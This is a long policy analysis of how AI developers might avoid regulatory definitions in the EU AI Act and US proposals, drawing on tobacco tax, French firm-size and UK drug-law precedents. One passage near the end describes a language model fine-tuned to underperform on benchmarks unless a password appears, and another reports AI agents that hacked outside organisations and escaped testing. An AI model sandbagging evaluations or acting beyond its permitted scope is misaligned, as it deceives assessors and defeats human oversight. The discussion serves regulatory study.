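| Customer service chatbot | Its provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with AI |
| General-purpose model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Its provider need not prepare technical documentation for authorities or information for companies that build on it |
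| General-purpose model with systemic risk | None |

The provider of the fourth product must still have a policy on complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Releasing Shortlist's code under an open-source licence would not exempt it, because the system has a high-risk purpose.

To qualify under Article 53(2), the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Yew and colleagues cite a criticism that the Act does not define a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published a month after their paper, address much of this. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or restricts users above a certain size. Meta calls its Llama models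 open source, but their licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so they would not qualify. Chinese models whose licences make large commercial users negotiate separately probably would not qualify either.

Open-washing, the practice of calling a model open while keeping important parts closed, appears to be common. In 2024 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse examined more than forty text and image generators and found that many "open source" models had open weights at best and came with little information about their training data. Such a model can still qualify for the exemption, because Article 53(2) does not require the provider to publish its training data or code.

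Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could also open-source a model that hardly anyone can afford to run, or one without the safety classifiers that would make it usable. The first strategy has limited value because a model that needs very expensive hardware is often large enough to exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold and lose the exemption. The second is more plausible for a smaller model, whose provider could publish the weights to gain the exemption and sell the only practical version, with its safety software, as a service.

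The drafters wanted the exemption to encourage research and innovation. Volunteers who give software away may have no money for compliance, and anyone can inspect what they publish. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or stop people from removing safeguards. This is a good reason to deny the exemption to models with systemic risk.

Since the exemption mostly removes duties to supply information, it could depend on what the provider has published instead of on the licence. A provider would not have to write separate documentation for customers if it had already published how to run the model, what its limits were and how it had been tested. Publishing only the weights would not be enough. Checking what a provider has published would take more work than checking a licence, but an official could do it without the provider's cooperation because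 all the evidence would be public.

### Scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university that trains a model to study how language models learn should not have to complete the same paperwork as a company selling hiring software, and requiring it would prevent some research.

The article does not clearly exclude commercial research from its exemption. Yew and colleagues give two examples of attempts to exploit similar exemptions. Japan used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. American companies accused of infringing patents have claimed that their commercial activities were experiments, but courts rejected this argument in the cases the paper cites.

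The word "sole" makes the exemption narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. If Shortlist's maker invited ten employers to join a "research study" in which the software ranked real applicants, and the employers used the rankings to decide whom to interview, research would no longer be the only purpose. The Act separately exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but expressly excludes tests in real-world conditions. Those tests have their own rules, which generally require participants' informed consent.

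A harder problem arises when research results are used in a product. Yew and colleagues note that the same team sometimes does both research and product work, and that datasets meant only for research have ended up in commercial use, sometimes deliberately. A company could label a project as research while knowing that its product team would probably use the results. The finished product would still have to comply with the Act, but the company might be unable to show where the data came from or what was wrong with them, because nobody had to keep records during the research.

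A research exemption could last only as long as nobody outside the study relies on the system's output and nobody uses its data or weights in a product. Before moving either into a product, a company would have to document where it came from and its known faults. Researchers would have to keep basic records from the start in case their work later became commercial, which is a small burden for a company but a larger one for a university student. The rule could exempt students and academic researchers from keeping these records unless they planned to transfer the work to a company.

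## How firms responded to names and thresholds in older laws

Most evidence on how AI companies respond to definitions comes from single cases, such as GPT-4.1 or the chips Nvidia designed to fall just under export limits. Older laws on tobacco, employment and drugs have been in force long enough for researchers to measure how whole industries responded.

### Pipe tobacco and heavier cigars

In April 2009 the United States raised its federal tobacco taxes. Smokers had been using small cigars and loose roll-your-own tobacco as cheap substitutes for factory-made cigarettes, so Congress taxed all three at the same rate. It raised the taxes on pipe tobacco and cheap large cigars much less. The table gives figures from GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2012) for fiscal years, which end in September.

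| Product | Tax before | Tax after | Sales in 2008 | Sales in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | $1.10 per pound | $24.78 per pound | 19.7 million pounds | 5.2 million pounds |
| Pipe tobacco | $1.10 per pound | $2.83 per pound | 3.2 million pounds | 30.5 million pounds |
| Small cigars | $1.83 per thousand | $50.33 per thousand | 5.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Large cigars | 20.72% of the maker's price, up to $48.75 per thousand | 52.75%, up to $402.60 per thousand | 4.8 billion | 10.3 billion |

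Pipe smoking had not become more common. The tax code defines pipe and roll-your-own tobacco by the use each is suitable for and how consumers are likely to buy it, based on "appearance, type, packaging, or labeling". This sounds partly functional, but in practice the tax depended on the label, because much the same tobacco can go into a pipe or a cigarette paper. GAO approached 15 makers of pipe tobacco, and the three that agreed to talk had all switched from roll-your-own. One had changed the cut but admitted there was no real difference. Another company's representative knew of no difference except the tax.

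In June 2009 the Treasury tightened the labelling rules. Packages had to show the words "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appeared, and could not suggest any other use. Sales kept shifting to pipe tobacco, because the rule made the label more prominent without giving inspectors a way to check that it was accurate. The Treasury then asked for comments on physical tests, such as moisture and width of cut. Companies disagreed about which to use, and some warned that smokers could grind wide-cut tobacco at home.

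The law defines a cigar as small if a thousand of them weigh three pounds or less, about 1.4 grams each. Many small cigars were already close to that weight, so manufacturers could make them "large" on the same machines by packing the tobacco more tightly. For cigars that the maker sold at $50 per thousand, this cut the tax per thousand from $50.33 to $26.38. The weight was easy to check, but Treasury officials said they had no authority to recover the lost revenue because the manufacturers had legitimately changed their product.

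Yew and colleagues report that Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small 2001 model, to count as a light truck so that it would face less strict environmental requirements than a passenger car. Most buyers presumably used it as a passenger car.

GAO estimated the lost tobacco revenue by projecting what sales would have been if nobody had switched products, assuming that smokers would buy less as prices rose. It estimated a loss of $615 million to $1.1 billion by September 2011, and GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the loss at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. There was no comparison group, so some of the shift might have happened anyway. But both kinds of loose tobacco had carried the same tax until 2009, sales changed direction at once, and manufacturers explained why they had switched.

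The shift has lasted. Roll-your-own fell from about 78% of the loose tobacco market in 2008 to 5% in 2024, while large cigars rose from about half of all cigars to 98%, according to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025). In 2012, GAO recommended that Congress consider taxing both kinds of loose tobacco equally. With equal taxes, manufacturers would gain nothing by choosing one label over the other, so the law would not need a better definition. Congress had not equalized the taxes by July 2025.

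### French firms with 49 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the authorities monthly details of its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007 that covered about 2.2 million French firms a year. Their main estimates use manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. They found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and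 Reallocation*, also describe a cluster of firms at 49 employees.

A large number of firms at 49 proves little by itself, because small firms are always more common than large ones. To detect clustering, researchers have to estimate how many firms there would have been at each size without the law. They can do this because firm sizes usually follow a smooth curve called a power law. For the French manufacturers it was roughly:

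number of firms with n employees ∝ n^−1.8

On this curve, there are about 71% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 25, but only about 4% fewer with 50 than with 49. A sharp drop between 49 and 50 therefore stands out. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line, as the Banque de France explains in its summary of the study, so any departure from it is easy to see.

The French line bulges from about 46 employees, dips between 50 and 58, and then continues at the same slope but lower. The bulge and the dip come from firms that would otherwise have been slightly larger. Firms with much more to gain from growing accepted the duties, and the line beyond the dip is lower because of what the duties cost them. Garicano and colleagues estimate that this cost is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, which in their model leaves about 9% fewer firms at each size beyond the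 dip.

Garicano and colleagues put the total cost to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to offset the duties. Their earlier draft gave less than 1% with flexible wages and more than 5% with rigid ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the model and its assumptions. The 3.4% includes more than the cost of clustering, since most of it comes from higher unemployment, and it leaves out benefits such as any reduction in workplace accidents.

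### Too few AI models to show a cluster

The method requires accurate measurements of firm size. Garicano and colleagues show that the French bulge would be almost impossible to see if the recorded sizes were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The drop at 50 is also less clear in the real data when they count full-time equivalents instead of people. They note that studies in countries such as India and Italy have found relatively little clustering at legal thresholds, perhaps because of poor data, uneven enforcement or overlapping rules.

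The method also needs many observations, and there are only a handful of frontier AI models. Suppose 30 models had used between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a smooth curve predicted three of them between 8 × 10^24 and the EU threshold of 10^25. Chance alone would produce six or more in that range, at least twice the expected number, about one time in twelve. If researchers expected 300 models there and found 600, they could rule out chance.

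Nobody knows what the smooth curve for AI models should look like. Developers had trained few models of this size before lawmakers chose the thresholds, and their compute use keeps growing. The measurements are also not accurate enough, because many developers do not publish their training compute.

### Britain's ban on psychoactive effects

Britain has tried replacing a list of named drugs with a functional definition. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls particular substances, so producers of "legal highs" altered the chemistry slightly, and shops sold the new versions openly until the government banned those too.

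The Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since May 2016, bans the supply for human consumption of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect. The Act defines this as affecting a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, as well as drugs already controlled by the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971.

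The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and another 31 specialist shops that had closed. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 19 were still active when the law took effect and three remained in August 2017, though another 17 said they had moved to other EU countries. Earlier enforcement under other laws explains some of the decline, as it had already nearly ended shop sales in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

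The evidence on use and harm is more mixed:

- In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. The survey misses prisoners and many homeless people.
- In prisons, use remained widespread and in some cases rose.
- Street dealers took over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, became stronger. Their potency was also rising in other countries.
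- Deaths in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, according to official figures cited in The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* In Scotland they rose considerably.

The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had apparently achieved most of its main aims. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for drug law reform, interprets the same review as an admission of "extensive failure". The ban applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. In December 2016 the government also moved a major group of synthetic cannabinoids to the 1971 Act, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two laws.

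The new definition stopped shops from avoiding the law by switching to a slightly different molecule, but it had much less effect on dealers willing to break the law. It also did not clearly end the development of new drugs. Laboratories working with the Home Office identified eight new substances in 2016/17, the same as the year before, although these numbers are too small to show a trend. The Home Office suggests that producers may still have a reason to avoid the 1971 Act, because its penalties are stronger, and to avoid drug laws in other countries.

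### Disputes over laughing gas and laboratory tests

Defendants contested which substances the Act covered. In *R v Chapman* (2017), people accused of supplying nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, relied on the exemption for medicines. The Court of Appeal held that whether the exemption applies depends on the particular product. The canisters were not medicines, because nobody had made them for medical use and the defendants intended to supply them purely for recreation. In *R v Rochester* (2018), the court confirmed that the gas can produce a psychoactive effect. Other defendants lost in the Crown Court after arguing that laboratory tests did not prove that synthetic cannabinoids have such an effect.

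The courts therefore sided with the prosecution in all three kinds of dispute, but the prosecution had more to prove under a functional definition. For a drug on the 1971 list, prosecutors need only identify the substance. For a new compound under the 2016 Act, the police may have to commission tests of its effects and find expert witnesses. The test results can help in later cases involving the same compound.

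Winning in court did not reduce the use of nitrous oxide. In both 2013/14 and 2017/18, about 2.3% of people aged 16 to 59 had used it in the past year. In Hansard's *Nitrous Oxide Debate* (2023), a government minister told the House of Lords that larger tanks were believed to have increased how much and how often people used the gas. Later that year the government added the gas to the 1971 list by name, which made possession an offence too.

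### What carries over to AI

The tobacco case is the closest to AI relabelling. A general-purpose model, like loose tobacco, suits several uses, so a definition based on suitability may not separate one product from another. Companies therefore have a reason to choose the label with the lightest requirements, and stricter rules on wording may not help. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by setting similar requirements for similar products, for example by requiring the same safety report for an "experimental" public release as for a finished one. But the incentive may be weaker for large AI companies. A tobacco company saved about $22 in tax on every pound it relabelled, whereas the cost of writing a safety report does not rise with each customer.

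There are too few frontier developers for regulators to detect clustering below a compute threshold statistically, but regulators have less need for statistics because they could examine every developer near the threshold. No inspector could ask every French firm why it had stopped at 49 employees. Hiring laws are more like the French case because they cover thousands of employers. If employers had to report how much weight they gave to software in hiring decisions, researchers could look for a cluster just below the weight at which a law applied.

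Training compute is harder to verify than a cigar's weight, but better measurement would not solve the whole problem, because the cigar makers complied with the weight limit and still defeated its purpose. The French response was more limited because a firm that stopped at 49 employees generally had to give up the output of the people it did not hire. A developer that uses distillation to stay under a compute threshold may give up much less, so its position is closer to the cigar makers'.

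Compute thresholds also go out of date faster than headcount thresholds such as fifty employees, because 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a more capable model each year. A functional definition handles such changes better, as it did with new drugs, but testing is harder to keep up to date for AI than for drugs. An AI model's abilities can change with every update, whereas a compound's effects on the brain stay the same after the laboratory has tested it.

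The British ban worked best against shops and websites that needed customers to find them. Companies that sell AI openly also need this, and most would probably change or withdraw a product that a functional definition clearly covered. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and passes it on anonymously is more like a street dealer, and a better definition would do little to stop them.

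## Clauses meant to stop avoidance

Companies that sell openly tend to comply with the wording of a law, as the cigar makers did, so lawmakers can anticipate redesigns and new labels and write clauses to cover them. Some clauses let officials add a product that falls outside the main definition. Others tell officials to disregard a change that a company made only to avoid the law. Most of these clauses also make it harder for an honest company to know whether the law covers its product.

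### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a starting point and presumes that models above it have high-impact capabilities.

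A model below the threshold can therefore belong in the category before the Commission has decided anything. If a developer distils a frontier model using only 10^24 FLOP and the result is as good as the best models available, it meets the first condition, although the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition, or of learning that its model will meet it.
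2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the provider does not substantiate those arguments, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission may designate other models, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel.
5. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new and detailed reasons.
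6. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category, leaving out trade secrets.

The Commission applies the criteria in an annex, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, when it considers designating a model. These criteria are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market and the number of registered users. The annex presumes high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so a model can qualify even if it scores low on some criteria.

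This procedure reduces what a developer gains by training just under the threshold. The developer that used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 and ended at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to show that its model poses no systemic risk, as it would have above the threshold. The Commission can still impose the same duties, but it has to notice the model and justify its decision.

Designation would miss a specialised model that designs viruses, however dangerous, because it covers only general-purpose models. The comparison with "the most advanced" models creates another gap. A model that can help a novice make a weapon in 2026 may be far behind the best models by 2029. Its maker could then argue that it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it could help the novice just as much as before.

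The Commission has had little time to use these powers. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The scientific panel did not hold its second regular meeting until 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No designation of a model below the threshold appears to have become public by early December.

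Staffing may limit how often the Commission designates models. The unit that evaluates them had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That may be enough to examine a few prominent models each year, but probably not every distilled model that might match them.

In the first serious cases, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Designation cannot resolve those doubts, because it only puts models that the Act already covers in a stricter class.

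Developers lose some certainty, but the loss is limited. A developer whose model stays below the threshold cannot be sure that the model will stay out of the category, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal. But the criteria are public, and a developer can estimate fairly well how its model compares with the best ones on sale.

### Alternative and joint tests

A definition with two tests is harder to avoid if the drafter joins them with "or" rather than "and", because a company then has to escape both tests instead of just one.

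The final text of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dropped a performance test that an earlier draft had included. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces both versions. The May 2024 draft covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered one trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model above that threshold in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. The final text covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

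The table applies both versions to four hypothetical models. The costs are based on Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation, rented at $3 an hour in the first row and $0.75 in the others. "Yes" means the version covers the model.

| Model | May 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $337 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $84 million | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $8 million, as good as a 2024 model above the threshold | Yes | No |
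| 2 × 10^25 operations, $8 million, much weaker | No | No |

The third model is cheap and capable, the kind that worries critics of compute thresholds, and it meets neither part of the final definition. The second model falls outside the definition only because chips have become cheaper to rent, which could also have happened under New York's original spending test. The cost test made no difference when the legislature added it, because any training run above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have replaced the cost test.

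The performance test compared new models with ones trained above 10^26 operations "in 2024", but no model is known to have passed that threshold before 2025. Developers would have had to estimate the performance of a model that nobody had released. Because the comparison stayed fixed at 2024, ordinary models would also have reached that level as the technology improved, and the draft would eventually have covered a great many of them. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises over time. This keeps the group small but stops covering older models that are still dangerous.

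It's also unclear how the May draft would have treated distillation. A distilled model may perform as well as the older model, but the draft's test was whether the *quantity of computing power* was large enough to expect that performance. A developer could have argued that 4 × 10^23 operations would not normally produce such a model and that its performance came from the teacher model. A clause based on the finished model's performance, however the developer achieved it, would have been harder to avoid.

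In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Restoring the May draft's "or" would have only partly met this objection, because the draft's performance test used benchmarks of general ability, and a specialised model could score badly on those.

### Changing the number

Lawmakers can also let another body revise a threshold as technology changes. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It can revise the criteria for designation the same way. In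 California, the yearly review under SB 53 can lead only to a recommendation to the legislature.

The stronger power has not yet produced a different result. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July, the official text still set the threshold at 10^25.

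The delay may partly reflect disagreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Bertuzzi reports that tens of models were about to pass it, which is a reason to raise it, but distillation and more efficient training are reasons to lower it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25, would lose the presumption. The Commission could still designate the model, but would have to make the case itself. A threshold of 10^24 would cover many distilled models, along with many harmless ones.

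Revising a threshold does not affect models that avoided the rule before the revision. It also creates uncertainty for a developer that plans a training run while one threshold is in force and finishes it under another. A notice period of several months would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also give developers time to rush out models under the old rule.

Changing the number in a threshold doesn't help once the unit of measurement is outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

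### Legal obstacles for US agencies

A federal agency in the United States usually cannot change a definition quickly, even if Congress has told it to keep the definition current. It normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish the final rule, which then takes effect after another 30 to 60 days. The whole process takes several months to several years. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten them by statute.

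The courts are a further obstacle because they no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. They had to do so under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves which interpretation is best.

The Institute illustrates the difference with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the department would probably find it harder to win, because the statute told it to set efficiency standards for small motors but did not expressly tell it to define the term.

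A federal version of SB 1047's May draft could have the same problem. Suppose Congress covered every model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and an agency announced that in 2028 the equivalent was 10^25 operations. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations could argue that Congress never authorised the agency to choose a number. Congress could prevent this by explicitly giving the agency that power.

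But it is hard to decide how much power to give the agency. If Congress let it adjust only the compute figure, it could not respond to a new kind of AI that needed very little compute. If Congress let it define "frontier model" freely, a developer could challenge the definition under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. The Institute imagines an agency that adds a test of capabilities after using a compute threshold for ten years. A sceptical court might decide that Congress had not clearly authorised the change.

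A related doctrine limits how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. It matters less now because the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect the Court to strengthen it, however. Congress could reduce the risk under both doctrines by naming the dangers it has in mind and listing the kinds of evidence an agency may use, much as the EU's Annex XIII does.

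The Institute also describes a definition that would partly update itself by covering models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand. American chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official inventory as new and requires companies to go through the regulator before making it. The definition would cover a new, unfamiliar model even if it was trained with little compute, and models would leave the category as officials became familiar with them. Someone would have to decide when a model was familiar enough to leave. The definition would also miss models whose dangers are well understood, so it would need a separate rule for known risks.

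### Substance over form

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who rearrange their affairs to fit a definition. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within days, so that the transfer met the legal definition of a corporate reorganisation. The US Supreme Court ruled that she still owed the tax because the second company had no business purpose.

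Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer also has "a substantial purpose" other than reducing that tax. Even a taxpayer who acted in good faith owes a penalty of 20% of any underpayment that results from relying on a transaction that fails the test, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

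A lawmaker could apply the same idea to AI. The table compares a clause modelled on the tax rule with one that depends only on what the product does. The maker of Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring software, made the first and last changes only to escape the law.

| Change | Tax-style clause | Clause based on effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rename Shortlist a document organiser | Still covered | Still covered |
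| Replace its model with a cheaper distilled one that ranks people in the same order | Still covered | Still covered |
| Train a large model on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 | Arguable | Arguable |
| Remove the scores and show every application in order of arrival | Still covered | Not covered |

The last row shows why lawmakers should not copy the tax rule unchanged. A company that removes the scores has done what the law was meant to encourage, even if its only reason was to avoid paperwork. Purpose matters under the tax rule because the government wants the revenue whatever the taxpayer does, but a safety law should stop covering a product once the risk is gone.

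Without the test of purpose, however, the clause is close to a function-based definition added to a rule based on a label or a number. It has the same advantages and the same main drawback, which is that somebody has to test the product. Officials also need an earlier version of the product to compare it with. Nvidia designed the H20 for China from the beginning, and a start-up may plan from its first day to train at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither company has changed a covered product into an exempt one, so officials would have to imagine what it would have built without the rule.

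Existing EU digital laws contain narrower clauses. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the Act's thresholds. This would apply to a platform that split one app into two so that neither had enough users to meet the threshold, but not to one that stopped accepting new users. The AI Act has no clause this direct on compute, although Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount, which should stop a developer from counting one training run in pieces.

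The AI Act addresses circumvention elsewhere, as in Recital 22 on foreign systems. Article 80 provides for fines if a provider classified a system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent" the requirements. This could apply to a provider that used the Article 6(3) filter while its own emails described the software as deciding who got a job. A provider that had avoided writing such things down would be much harder to fine, although an authority could still order it to comply.

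The main objection to broad anti-avoidance clauses is that they are unfair. People should be able to rely on a limit set by law, and it seems wrong to punish a company for staying within it. Learned Hand, one of the appeal judges who ruled against Gregory, accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible. Such clauses also let officials treat similar companies differently. The tax rule creates uncertainty too. In 2010 the Internal Revenue Service said it would not rule in advance on whether the rule was relevant to a taxpayer's plans.

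Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by using the clause only to classify products, not to punish past conduct. If an official found that a renamed product still ranked applicants, the company would have a few months to comply before any fines applied. Companies could also have a right to a binding answer before release. Some uncertainty would remain, but the consequences of guessing wrong would be much milder. The drawback is that a company might as well try to avoid the rule if the worst outcome is having to comply later.

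### Outside assessors and penalties

All these clauses depend on someone applying them, and under most AI rules the regulated company is the first to do so. Yew and colleagues trace several of the avoidance strategies they catalogue to this "self-grading loophole" in the AI Act, and suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to assess risks. They note that a recital in the Act limits outside assessment because certifiers still have little experience with AI.

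They also want lawmakers to clarify that adding a person or a layer of conventional software does not take an AI system out of scope. They would use technical standards to specify what a company must publish to benefit from the open-source exemption, and how to count compute when a developer spreads training across many devices. Such training can be very hard to measure, which gives the developer a plausible excuse for not knowing that it passed a threshold.

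Clarifications of this kind seldom make a rule much less certain and often make it more certain, but they cover only the tricks that someone has foreseen. In one example from the catalogue, a customer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. To avoid this, the customer steers the system with carefully written prompts instead of training it further, and argues that it has modified nothing. A standard could say that prompts count if they change the system's behaviour enough, but the next customer might connect the system to a new database instead, which that clarification would not cover.

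An outside assessor can respond to new tricks, but only with access to the right evidence. Yew and colleagues describe how a developer can mislead an assessor about a model's capabilities by choosing benchmarks on which the model looks ordinary or by training it to underperform. In work they cite, researchers fine-tuned a language model so that its score on a benchmark depended on whether the prompt contained a password. Volkswagen similarly used software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. An assessor who can choose the tests, fine-tune the model and read the training records is much more likely to find such a trick than one who sees only the scores.

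The EU is still working out who should evaluate general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, but argues that access is necessary but insufficient because providers still partly define what "frontier", "safe" and a conclusive test mean. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, such as when a company stops testing. The taxonomy would expose weak definitions but would not require companies to change them.

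Outside evaluation has some support in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

However, audits don't catch companies that wrongly classify themselves as exempt if only covered companies must be audited, as under New York City's hiring law. A regulator would also have to examine companies that claim to be exempt. It could examine a random sample of them each year, which would give every company a reason to classify itself honestly.

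Penalties can make up for infrequent inspections, but only to a point. Yew and colleagues cite compliance costs of up to €400,000. A company that saves that much by misclassifying its product and risks a €15 million fine gains on average if the chance of a fine is below about 2.7%. For small companies, the Act caps fines at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. A small company with €10 million in turnover would therefore risk at most €300,000 for breaking a duty with a 3% cap, which is less than the €400,000 it saved. An order to withdraw the product might deter it more than the fine.

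Regulators also need to distinguish evasion from error. If every mistake led to a large fine, cautious companies would register harmless products, leaving officials less time to review dangerous ones. A reasonable compromise would be a small penalty for a careless classification and a large one for hiding or falsifying the facts behind it.

### Official control without a published definition

A government can also avoid drafting difficulties by deciding case by case. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government would get access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

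On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, concluded that the government was in practice licensing models. The government used the label "voluntary", but a company that had seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks would have had good reason not to rely on it.

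This kind of control is almost impossible to design around. The government published no threshold or description to identify the models it would act against, so developers had no limit to stay just below. Officials could have acted within days against a distilled model, a cheap one or one with a harmless-sounding name. That speed is valuable when a new ability appears suddenly and a full rulemaking would take a year.

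A clause that lets officials decide which models to cover works only on models they know about and can still control, which excludes open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also depends on officials wanting to act. A published threshold applies to companies whether or not the government likes them, but without any criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two similar models alike.

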